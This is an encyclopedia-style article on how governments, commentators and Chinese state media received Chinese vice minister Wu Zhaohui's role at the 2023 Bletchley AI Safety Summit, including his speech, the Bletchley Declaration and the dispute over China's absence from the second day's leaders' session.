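# International reception of Wu Zhaohui's participation at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

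## China's invitation, Wu's speech and the disputed second day

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments, companies and researchers met there to discuss the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. China sent a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, an AI scientist and then a vice minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Wu spoke at the opening session, and on the same day China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks. Wu was not seen in public on the second day. His ministry later said he had attended, and British officials would not discuss it.

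The summit's purpose was to consider the risks of AI and discuss how internationally coordinated action could reduce them, according to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and the summit had five objectives. Two were mainly matters for states: a shared understanding of the risks, and a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. The other three concerned what developers should do, which research countries might share (including model testing), and how AI could do good.

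Wu had already spoken publicly about advanced AI in a June 2023 keynote at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference, an AI meeting. CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated a Chinese newspaper's report of the speech as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu told the audience that ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of general artificial intelligence and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected the merging of human and machine cognition to produce new forms of intelligence, including superintelligence, which would be more valuable and more disruptive. Most of the reported speech is about labour, business models and growth. It ends with an appeal for international cooperation and "open sharing", which Wu repeated at Bletchley.

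### The invitation

The Financial Times noted in September 2023 that British officials had initially described the summit as one for "like-minded countries". On 19 September, James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed that Britain had nevertheless invited China, a decision some members of his party opposed. Hughes (2023) reported the announcement that afternoon in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. The Chinese embassy in London could not immediately say whether China would attend, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

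The terms of the invitation stayed vague. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times a few days later that Britain was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation. CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*, a secondary summary, reports that Cleverly confirmed an invitation to "parts of the summit". The Reuters report carried by VOA does not mention this limit. If the summary is right, Britain planned a partial role for China from the start. Dowden's remark is consistent with that but does not prove it.

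Two government announcements in October bear on how people later heard Wu's speech. On 17 October the US Department of Commerce tightened its controls on exporting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 18 October President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposals for international AI rules. Dowden made Beijing's acceptance public on BBC radio on 26 October. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that he expected the Chinese to come but would "wait and see who actually turns up".

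Chinese participation extended beyond Vice Minister Wu, though he drew most of the attention. The 31 October version of the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a first-day roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI capability, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

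### What Wu said

Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme reserved part of that session, after remarks by the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, for "nations at the frontier of AI development", so Wu's slot placed China in that group. As he spoke, he sat on stage beside Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had issued the new chip controls two weeks before.

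English quotations from Wu's speech come mostly from the event's official translation and differ slightly between reports. Coulter, Sandle and James, reporting for Reuters, quote Wu as saying that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI". They report that he also wanted countries to pool what they know about AI and to release the technology "on open source terms", meaning free for others to use and adapt.

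Wu was fairly specific about safety, at least for a plenary speech. He called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and said countries should ensure that "AI always remains under human control", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also suggested using AI itself to prevent risks. He said development should be "people-centred", on condition of "ensuring social security", which presumably means the security of society, not welfare payments.

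Wu also called for the Global South to have more say in how the world governs AI, according to a paraphrase in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023). The fullest Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, covers the whole delegation's positions and not only the speech. It reports that the delegation asked countries to narrow gaps in both AI capability and the capacity to govern AI, and to give development and security equal weight.

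Finally, Wu said China was willing to increase "dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides and to contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI. The versions of the speech differ most on this offer. Coulter and colleagues quote a mechanism "with global participation in governance framework", which is hard to parse. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) refers to a governance framework "based on wide consensus", and the Xinhua summary lists both a mechanism with universal participation and a framework with broad consensus. The Chinese text probably had two separate items, a body that everyone can join and a set of rules that most can accept, which Coulter and colleagues' shorter quotation ran together.

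Little of this was new policy. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, one of the Chinese organisations present, quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative, which already contained the claim to equal rights and, almost word for word, the phrases about risk-level testing and human control. The initiative also supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations, whereas Wu named no venue in the reported parts of his speech. He did offer dialogue, but in open-ended terms, and none of the reports mentions a new commitment about what China would do with its own AI developers.

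### The Bletchley Declaration

The text China endorsed that day has more about the risks its signatories agree on than about their obligations. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of control. They single out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns.

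The declaration sets out two lines of work. The first is to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. The second is for each country to develop policies suited to those risks, including ways to evaluate and test models, while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". The signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, continue an inclusive dialogue and meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration sets no deadline for the policies, does not require any government to test a model, and creates no body to check compliance. Any government, including the American, British and Chinese governments, could therefore sign it without changing anything at home.

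Press reports disagree about how many signed the declaration. It lists 29 names (28 countries and the European Union), and the British press release issued that day gives the same total (UK government, 2023). *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) counts 29 countries, apparently including the EU, while Gale and Xing give 27 countries and the EU. New Zealand, which was listed as a confirmed attendee, added its name only on 23 October 2024.

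### The second day

The published programme for 2 November had two parallel meetings. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". Much of the confusion about Wu comes from treating these as one meeting.

Sunak's track received most of the publicity. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed the expected participants in the government session as the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. China was not on the list, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. At the closing news conference, a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded. He did not answer directly, but said it had been wrong both to oppose inviting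 China and to think it would never agree to anything.

On 3 November MOST said that Wu had been present on the Thursday, Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. When Reuters asked why he had missed the public events, the ministry referred the agency to the British organisers, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The headline places Wu at the leaders' meeting, but the article places him at a "ministerial" one and does not distinguish between the two tracks.

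Reuters offered three possible explanations for his invisibility.

- **The format was for allies.** On the first day Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that in some sessions like-minded countries would be working together, and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join".
- **China did not back the day's agreement on testing AI models**, and Britain wanted to show a united front. MOST declined to say why China had not agreed.
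- **Wu was too junior.** The other participants included the US vice president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission.

Dowden's explanation is the best supported. It matches how officials had described the summit before September, and Sunak used the same phrase afterwards, saying in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that "like-minded governments" and AI companies had reached the testing agreement. The agreement also supports Dowden's explanation. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants plan to test new models for national security and other risks, and to work with governments that have "aligned interests".

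The testing explanation may reverse cause and effect, because China could be missing from the agreement as a result of not having been in the room. The agreement names ten countries and the EU, leaving out 18 of the 28 countries behind the declaration, including China, India and Brazil. Protocol about rank might explain a missing handshake or photograph, but it is a weaker explanation for China's absence from a list of countries.

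China did support the other agreement of 2 November, for an international scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists China among the countries represented. According to the chair's summary, "Digital Ministers" committed to work on that report. One of the roundtables that Donelan chaired that day also discussed it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries. The simplest explanation is that Wu attended Donelan's track and not Sunak's. MOST could then truthfully say that he was present, and Britain could truthfully leave him off the list for the leaders' session. This is an inference, since the roundtable summaries name only the chairs.

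Other accounts are mostly consistent with this. The Guardian reported that Chinese officials were not invited to the more sensitive talks. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, says they were at Bletchley on both days but were not invited to a meeting on safety and security risks. Cuéllar (2023) was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that took part in the final closed session with Sunak. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, he recalls that the participants discussed how best to engage countries "including China", which seems unlikely if Wu was present. But he also writes that China signed the commitment to test models before release, which the official text contradicts. He seems to have confused the testing agreement with the declaration, so his article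 is weak evidence about who agreed to what.

In the statement Reuters reported, MOST did not say which session Wu attended. It is unclear whether Britain ever offered China the testing agreement, and therefore whether China refused it or Britain excluded China. It is also unclear whether the two sides had agreed in advance that Wu would stay out of the photographs. Xinhua announced on the first day that the delegation would hold bilateral talks with "relevant countries", without naming them.

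## How Western governments and commentators judged China's presence

On 8 November 2023, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a fuller British account of the second day. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him as saying that Britain invited ministers from all 28 countries to Donelan's track and that China "participated fully". He said Sunak's track was always meant for like-minded countries. He also said China had not turned down the testing agreement, because British officials had decided early on that it would never be appropriate to discuss it with China. This is only the British version, but it fits the published programme and MOST's statement.

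British ministers had to defend a policy of including China when governments discussed the risks of AI and excluding it when they discussed security cooperation. Most of the criticism in Britain was of the decision to include China.

### The case for inviting China

The government's argument hardly changed between September and November. When Cleverly confirmed the invitation, Hughes quoted him as saying that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". Dowden told the Financial Times that he did not think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without engaging China. He said he was clear about the national security implications, but added that differences with less liberal countries should not rule out talking to them.

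Sunak (2023) made the best-known argument for engaging China in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. A week later, after China had endorsed the declaration, he went further and said that a serious strategy "has to begin with" engaging them. The October claim is easier to defend because it requires only that Britain try, so a Chinese refusal would not have refuted it. The November claim fits poorly with the summit's most concrete measure, the testing agreement, which Britain had just concluded without China.

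Clifford told the committee that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so each side would test the companies in its own jurisdiction. He added that the testing was "quite intrusive" and depended on long-standing security cooperation. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP who thought the invitation sensible, asked what it would mean for the world if China stayed outside the testing agreement. Clifford replied that China already controlled its own companies more strictly than any Western country did, partly because the state restricts speech, and that the two sides' standards might align over time.

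The argument from separate markets does not account for open-source models, which do not stay in one jurisdiction, whichever country they come from. Clifford also told the committee that open-source release was among the hardest subjects at the summit, because nobody can take back a model once it is published.

Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University who studies China's technological capabilities, told Henshall that the invitation was "so important" because China and the US were the two major players in developing frontier models. But he also said that ErnieBot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, lagged behind ChatGPT, which sometimes did better even when users wrote in Chinese. Ding thought heavy Chinese investment could soon change this, so the case for inviting China rested partly on what its companies were likely to build next.

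Conservative and Labour MPs supported inviting China, some before the government had decided. In June, when Downing Street was still speaking only of like-minded countries, The Independent quoted Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative chair of the Commons defence committee, as saying that China "absolutely" should be invited. Ellwood compared AI to nuclear power and wanted strict international rules that everyone agreed to from the start. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who chaired the business and trade committee, wrote in August that China "ought to be" there, according to UKTN (2023). He accepted that tension between China and the US would keep military AI off the agenda.

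Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, written for the research organisation GovAI, thought the summit might be a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. Petropoulos, in *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, argued that excluding China would make the British public less safe. On stage with Sunak after the summit, Elon Musk called China's presence "essential" and added, "If they're not participants, it's pointless," according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper also noted that Musk had received almost royal treatment on a visit to China in May, so he was not a neutral observer.

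### The Conservative objections

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him on the day of his October speech to ask him to reconsider the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length. Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to help oppress millions of people, and that it saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also thought nobody could reasonably expect China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

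The government did not dispute Truss's description of the Chinese state. When a reporter asked in September whether China counted as "like-minded", Sunak's spokesman called it "an authoritarian country" and "a significant challenge", according to Hughes. Truss thought this disqualified China from attending, while ministers took it as a reason to choose carefully what they discussed with China.

Truss's prediction about compliance is harder to assess because the declaration contains so little that a government could break. A Chinese breach is therefore unlikely and would be fairly harmless, but for the same reason China's signature could do little to prove her wrong.

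Truss's most pointed argument concerned Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment Dowden, then digital secretary, had decided in 2020 to remove from Britain's 5G networks. She called that decision correct and said it should have guided the invitations to Bletchley. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Huawei's equipment would have remained in British infrastructure for years, whereas a delegate at a discussion of AI risks gains no comparable access. Britain also held the talks on model testing without China.

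Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected to any engagement with China, so limiting its role at the summit could not answer his objection. In September he told the Daily Mail that China was a threat and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK. He said this shortly after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that by late October he was saying the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

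The government's formal reply to the security worries was thin. On 19 September, an MP asked how the science department had assessed the invitation's effect on national security. The department's written answer of 17 October, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), repeats Cleverly's argument almost word for word and concludes that inviting China was in the national interest. It mentions biological and cyber attacks as dangers that frontier AI might create, but does not describe any assessment of what China might gain from attending. Officials may have made one and kept it private.

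Bob Seely, a Conservative member of the foreign affairs committee, had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, but he told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". He saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but thought it wrong to shut China out before the conversation had started. His worry is more practical than Truss's or Duncan Smith's, and Britain's decision to keep China out of the testing talks partly addressed it.

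After the summit, ministers claimed to have won the argument. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the record of a Commons debate on 9 November, Donelan said sceptics had variously predicted that China would not attend, would not sign, and would not agree to keep collaborating in the long term. She said it had done all three. China's attendance and signature are matters of record, but its agreement to keep collaborating was only a week old and did not show that it would do so. Donelan's list did not include Truss's prediction, which was about whether China would keep its word.

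By then, the main parties had largely stopped arguing about China. Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, did not mention it and instead asked what would happen if an AI company decided to stop cooperating with a voluntary scheme. Truss had raised a similar question about China. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged that Sunak appeared to have "ridden out the controversy" that China's attendance could have caused. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the invitation to China "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

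### Allied reservations

Evidence of opposition from allied governments is scarcer. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, which appears to condense a POLITICO report of August 2023, says Britain was considering Chinese involvement despite resistance from Japan, the US and the EU. It adds that Britain might limit China to policy discussions and keep it away from the central diplomatic events. The summary does not name any officials or explain what each government objected to, so it cannot show how strong the resistance was.

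Forrest and Devlin reported on 26 October that Chinese officials would attend only the first day. If the August date is right, officials were already considering a limited role for China before the spying row became public in September, so the row did not start the plan, though it may well have made a smaller role more attractive to Downing Street. Clifford also denied any late change of plan. The press seems to have mistaken China's exclusion from Sunak's track for exclusion from the whole second day.

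American and European officials said little in public about China's presence, and the main press reports quote none of them on Wu or his speech. Raimondo came closest when, sharing the stage with Wu, she said that nations compete vigorously but "can and must search for global solutions to global problems", according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Her remark is compatible with Sunak's argument but does not endorse the invitation. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had spoken about China and AI during talks in Beijing in September. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reports her view that dialogue with China was still needed although the two sides' approaches were "far apart". She was not discussing the summit, so her words are evidence only of the EU's general attitude.

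Some commentators stated the reservations that officials kept private. Bradford (2023), writing for Project Syndicate while the guest list was still open, said the organisers' biggest decision was whether to invite China. The alternative was a smaller meeting of the G7 and other countries that wanted liberal democracy to be the foundation of a digital society. An editorial in Table.Media (2023) asked why Sunak had invited China when it used AI against its own population in exactly the ways Europeans and Americans wanted to protect their people from. The summit, however, focused on misuse and loss of control of frontier models, which a government that spies on its citizens can also fear. The editorial's question is a better one for a summit meant to agree on how governments should use AI.

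### What China's signature was worth

Most early expert verdicts were favourable, though they addressed different questions. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, advised that Britain could use the event to assert itself in AI governance if it took a "delicate approach" to China. It did not judge what China would do. Cuéllar's article for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) put more weight on the scientific panel under Bengio, which he thought could be the first step towards a permanent international body assessing advanced AI. China supported that work, so his argument implies that its participation had value apart from the declaration.

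Clifford made the strongest claim for the declaration, calling bringing China to the table "a huge step forward for international governance of AI". He pointed out that the countries had previously had no shared statement of what frontier AI was or what risks it carried, but admitted that the drafters "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee, called it a considerable achievement to get the US, the EU and China to agree a text. Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party was more cautious, telling the Commons that the declaration was a useful baseline but that "it will be ongoing engagement that counts".

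Hall and Ray took the declaration as a sign that governments across the ideological spectrum were worried about AI. But they also wrote that "nebulous long-term risks" might unite countries more readily than disputes over disinformation or copyright. If they are right, the breadth of the agreement is weaker evidence of trust between China and the West than the headlines suggested. Their explanation is only partly convincing because the declaration does mention disinformation, though countries can mention a problem much more easily than they can agree on who is causing it.

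Some commentators also questioned whether Beijing meant what it signed. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China used its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in international agreements it had signed. But several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-authored a paper on 26 October calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found the timing "very interesting" and suspected that officials might have cleared the paper first. He thought Chinese officials might be worried about advanced AI, or that taking part in safety discussions might buy China time to develop its own. Signing a text without obligations is consistent with either explanation.

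### Whether shared risks can be separated from rivalry

Drexel, the most sceptical of the experts Henshall interviewed, heard two points of tension with the US in Wu's speech. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China but which some people in the West were beginning to oppose for fear of misuse. Wu also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as an allusion to the American chip export controls.

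Clifford's evidence partly supports the first reading. He named open-source release as a difficult subject in both the declaration and the roundtables, but did not say which countries took which side. The second reading is plausible but harder to confirm. Wu's phrase about equal rights was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced one day after the US tightened its controls, so Chinese officials had probably drafted it before they saw the new rules. But the US had imposed the original controls a year earlier, and those were reason enough to include the phrase.

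Drexel thought the controls mattered far more than anything said at Bletchley. He said that anyone who thought the US and China were "coming together on AI from this summit" was missing the bigger picture, because the US had declared "something close to economic war on China". The left-wing site MR Online reached a similar conclusion in its criticism of the summit. It described the divisions as "nigh impossible to paper over" and cited the order that Nvidia, the American chipmaker, immediately stop unlicensed shipments of two of its chips to China.

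Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, disagreed that rivalry on this scale rules out cooperation. He gave Henshall the example of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the US and the Soviet Union both supported in the middle of the Cold War. The treaty shows that hostile powers can agree on a narrow common interest, but it is less helpful for predicting cooperation on AI. It mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and let both superpowers keep theirs, whereas limits on frontier AI would require the US and China to restrict their own developers first.

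Drexel replied to Trager by citing more recent diplomacy. He said American diplomats had tried to treat climate change, space debris and biological risks as separate problems, and had come to believe that China "chronically subordinates" such common interests to its competition with the US. He presented this as the American perception, and a Chinese diplomat could presumably make a similar complaint about chip controls announced two weeks before a summit on cooperation. Even so, his account is evidence of how the two governments behave, unlike the nuclear precedent.

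Drexel also suggested that if Chinese leaders concluded that the export controls had made it impossible to keep pace, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the US down. Trager thought that many in the US government hoped the controls would be "enough when it comes to governance", but he saw "real reasons to question that". He preferred to keep the summits going alongside the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

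These disputes involve two separate questions. Clifford and Donelan thought a non-binding promise from Beijing had some value, but Truss disagreed. Trager and Drexel disagreed about whether governments can separate the shared risks of AI from their rivalry. Trager's precedent, the 1968 treaty, is relevant only to this second question because it was binding and came with inspections. A reader could accept his argument in full and still agree with Truss about the declaration.

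## How Chinese officials and media presented the summit

Chinese officials and state media presented the summit in two ways, often in the same article. In the first account, Britain had invited China because nobody could govern AI without it, and China used the invitation to speak for developing countries. In the second, Britain and its allies wanted China's help with shared risks but excluded it from the real decisions. Official reports from the summit gave only the first account. The second came mainly from newspapers and the academics they interviewed, and most of it was published before the summit's second day.

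### The official account

Xinhua, the state news agency, published the main official report on 1 November. It wrote little about the summit and a good deal about the Global AI Governance Initiative, often in the initiative's own words. The initiative's Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, begins by calling AI governance a common task that bears on the fate of all humanity. Xinhua's Chinese report of what the delegation said at Bletchley, reproduced in Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"), repeats that sentence verbatim. The Chinese text also confirms that Wu's "ensuring social security" meant the safety of society.

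Other state outlets mostly repeated this account. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, ran the Xinhua text almost unchanged, and China Daily's Hong Kong site carried it as *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023). *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (Xing, 2023) reported that the domestic broadcaster, CCTV, had said Wu was expected to reflect "the general concerns of the Global South". A second CGTN report, *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023), introduced China's aims with "As a developing country". The agreement between these outlets is weak corroboration because they were largely passing on the same text.

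MOST published Wu's speech on its website the same day, according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). But the passage the newspaper took from the posted text closely matches Xinhua's report, so MOST may have posted a summary rather than a transcript.

Xinhua left out several lines that foreign reporters noticed: the calls for human control and for testing by risk level, the claim to equal rights, and the appeal for open-source release. It also did not mention the Bletchley Declaration, though it may have covered that separately. Censorship is unlikely to explain the omission of human control, because the phrase was already in an initiative Xi had announced. More likely, Xinhua's editors cared most about the parts on governance and developing countries.

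Huanqiu carried a fuller account by The Paper, a state-owned Shanghai news site. Its headline leads with China and the other signatories. The report quotes British media calling Wu's appearance on stage with Raimondo and Donelan a rare show of global unity, and it contrasts Sunak's concern about frontier models with Harris's concern about present harms. It describes the second day as a meeting for a small number of political leaders and technology executives and does not mention China's exclusion.

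### Global Times, from the spy row to the declaration

Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, followed the dispute more closely. On 17 September, two days before Britain confirmed the invitation, it published *UK continued hyping of 'China spies' farce exposed Sunak admin's weakness* (2023). The Guardian had reported that Sunak might admit Chinese officials for only one day. Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, told Global Times that China could respond by refusing to come and that Britain would be "shooting itself in the foot". Li Guanjie, a researcher in Shanghai, thought some Chinese companies might stay away out of fear for their safety.

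In the Chinese edition, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *英媒炒作“限制中方参加AI峰会”* ("British media hype 'limiting China's participation in AI summit'"), quoted Cui from the same interview as saying that Britain would lose more than China if China did not attend. Only the English article included the direct warning of a refusal, perhaps because British officials might read it. Chen and Zhao also cited a Nikkei report that Japan had told Britain it did not support inviting China.

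China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, blamed Washington for the proposed limits on China's participation. Its editorial of 18 September, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation might wait on the sidelines for others to decide, and told Sunak to "show some backbone". It gave no evidence that American objections had prompted the limits.

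The tone softened once Cleverly confirmed the invitation. On 20 September, Zhang (2023) reported Cleverly's reasons without criticism in *英媒:英国已邀请中国参加11月全球人工智能安全峰会* ("British media: UK has invited China to November's global AI safety summit"). A day later, the Chinese edition ran *绕开中国,何称“全球”人工智能峰会* ("Bypassing China, how can an AI summit be called 'global'?"), an opinion piece by the head of an industry body (Xiang, 2023). Xiang mocked Britain's indecision but wrote that China would not fuss over such pettiness. He also conceded that the US had the advantage in computing power, algorithms and large models, which the English articles did not dwell on.

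On 31 October, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) combined both stories. Shen Yi of Fudan University said the summit might lose all significance without China. He doubted that Britain had the industry or resources to lead, and predicted that most Western countries would pay little attention to any declaration, much as Truss had predicted China would. Qin An, of an expert committee on counter-terrorism and cyber security at the China Society of Police Law, said the "like-minded" countries were following the US in forming a "small circle" of core allies. He thought the allies were also competing with each other, and pointed out that President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit.

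The third article, published on 2 November, was much more positive about the result. Li Zonghui, of an institute for AI law at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told Global Times that people would one day see the declaration as the origin of AI governance. Li thought China's involvement mattered because it could speak for the Global South, where a technology gap might otherwise become a governance gap too, and because it could offer an alternative to the Western approach. He said the EU imposes rules in advance according to risk, whereas China lets companies sell AI first and regulates when needed.

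Li's first point was the official position, but the second is hard to reconcile with Chinese policy. Wu had just called for testing based on risk levels, the approach Li attributed to the EU. The article also mentions China's new ethics-review rules, which, according to Concordia AI, require an expert review of some sensitive AI applications before development starts. China may well leave more room for experiment than the EU, but it does not always wait for problems before regulating.

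Qin's complaint came after Li's praise, under the subheading "Toxic competition". Qin repeated the "small circle" argument, and the newspaper added that Western countries were being hypocritical by trying to "entice" China in some areas and "crack down" on it in others.

### The lines that Chinese and foreign outlets chose

Two Hong Kong outlets, the government's public broadcaster RTHK and the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, used copy from Reuters. The Post ran it under the headline *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The headlines below all appeared within about three days of the speech.

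| Source | Headline | What the report drew from Wu or the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit" | Developing countries' representation, rules with broad consensus |
| Xing, China Daily | "China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England" | The initiative and the Global South's concerns |
| Gale and Xing, China Daily | "AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway" | Communication on safe AI, an "open, fair, and effective" framework |
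| RTHK | "Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit" | Human control and testing by risk level |
| Reuters, South China Morning Post | "China, US and EU agree to work together" | Joint management of risk |
| NBC DFW, from CNBC | "China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash" (with the US) | The offer of dialogue, set against the chip dispute |

The two Chinese headlines that name China present it as calling for action, while the American headline places China's offer in the context of a dispute with Washington. Henshall's TIME article had a similar title, "AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight". None of the mainland reports of the speech mentions the chip controls. Reuters also highlighted the lines on equal rights and open source, which Drexel interpreted as signs of friction with the US. RTHK, a broadcaster run by the Hong Kong government,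 put human control in its headline, which is further evidence that the subject was not sensitive.

Hong Kong's English-language press also had more freedom than Chinese state media to concede a critic's point. *China's presence glorifies the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Bosu, 2023), an opinion piece for CGTN, described Truss's letter as typical of an "anti-Chinese culture" in Western countries. In the South China Morning Post, Horsfall supported the invitation but wrote that Truss's doubts about Chinese compliance "may well be true".

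### Was China shut out?

Global Times published Qin's remarks at 9.11 pm in Beijing, early afternoon in England, while the summit was still under way, so he could not have known how the second day would go. He was reacting to the September reports and to Dowden's comment that some sessions might not be appropriate for China.

The complaint was partly right, since Britain kept China out of Sunak's track and the testing agreement. But China was not confined to the first day, as the newspapers had feared it would be. Both British and Chinese accounts place Wu in the ministerial track. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* also places him in the closed meetings of government leaders, which would weaken the complaint further. Clifford's account to MPs makes this unlikely, and Hall and Ray may have relied on the press reports that confused the two tracks.

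India, Brazil and many other signatories of the declaration were also outside the testing agreement, so the "small circle" did not exclude China alone. The Chinese articles assert that Washington had a role but do not show it, and Clifford described the decision on testing as Britain's own.

Britain answered that the two kinds of meeting had different purposes. Donelan told CNBC that AI, like climate change, does not respect borders, so Britain at least had to try to engage China, according to NBC DFW. Clifford described testing models as a matter for security partners. Asked about the exclusion, Sunak said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process, Reuters reported. Britain's explanation is a fairly good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it is also an admission that Britain had decided where China could take part.

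Before the summit, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) had stated that the initiative opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". An agreement by countries to test their own companies' models does not obviously obstruct anyone, so the phrase fits the American chip controls better than it fits Bletchley.

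Chinese officials did not press the point in public afterwards. In *We will work with global community on AI*, an article for The Times of London on 11 November, Ambassador Zheng (2023) repeated the objection to exclusive groups as a general principle. He did not accuse Britain of forming one, and said China was ready to work with the international community, "including the UK". British and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Less than a week earlier, Zheng was still urging Britain not to overstretch the concept of national security, Xing (2025) reported in *Envoy calls for deeper sci-tech bonds with UK*.

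### How far the coverage reveals Beijing's intentions

The Communist Party controls the mainland press, so the coverage is good evidence of how officials wanted readers to see the summit. On 9 November, MOST's own newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, published *AI Global Summit* (2023), whose headline ends with "China's Presence Broadly Hailed". The newspaper took "broadly hailed" from Sifted, a European news site, and applied it to China's presence. Sifted had written that the summit was "broadly hailed as a diplomatic success", partly because Chinese and American officials sat at the same table.

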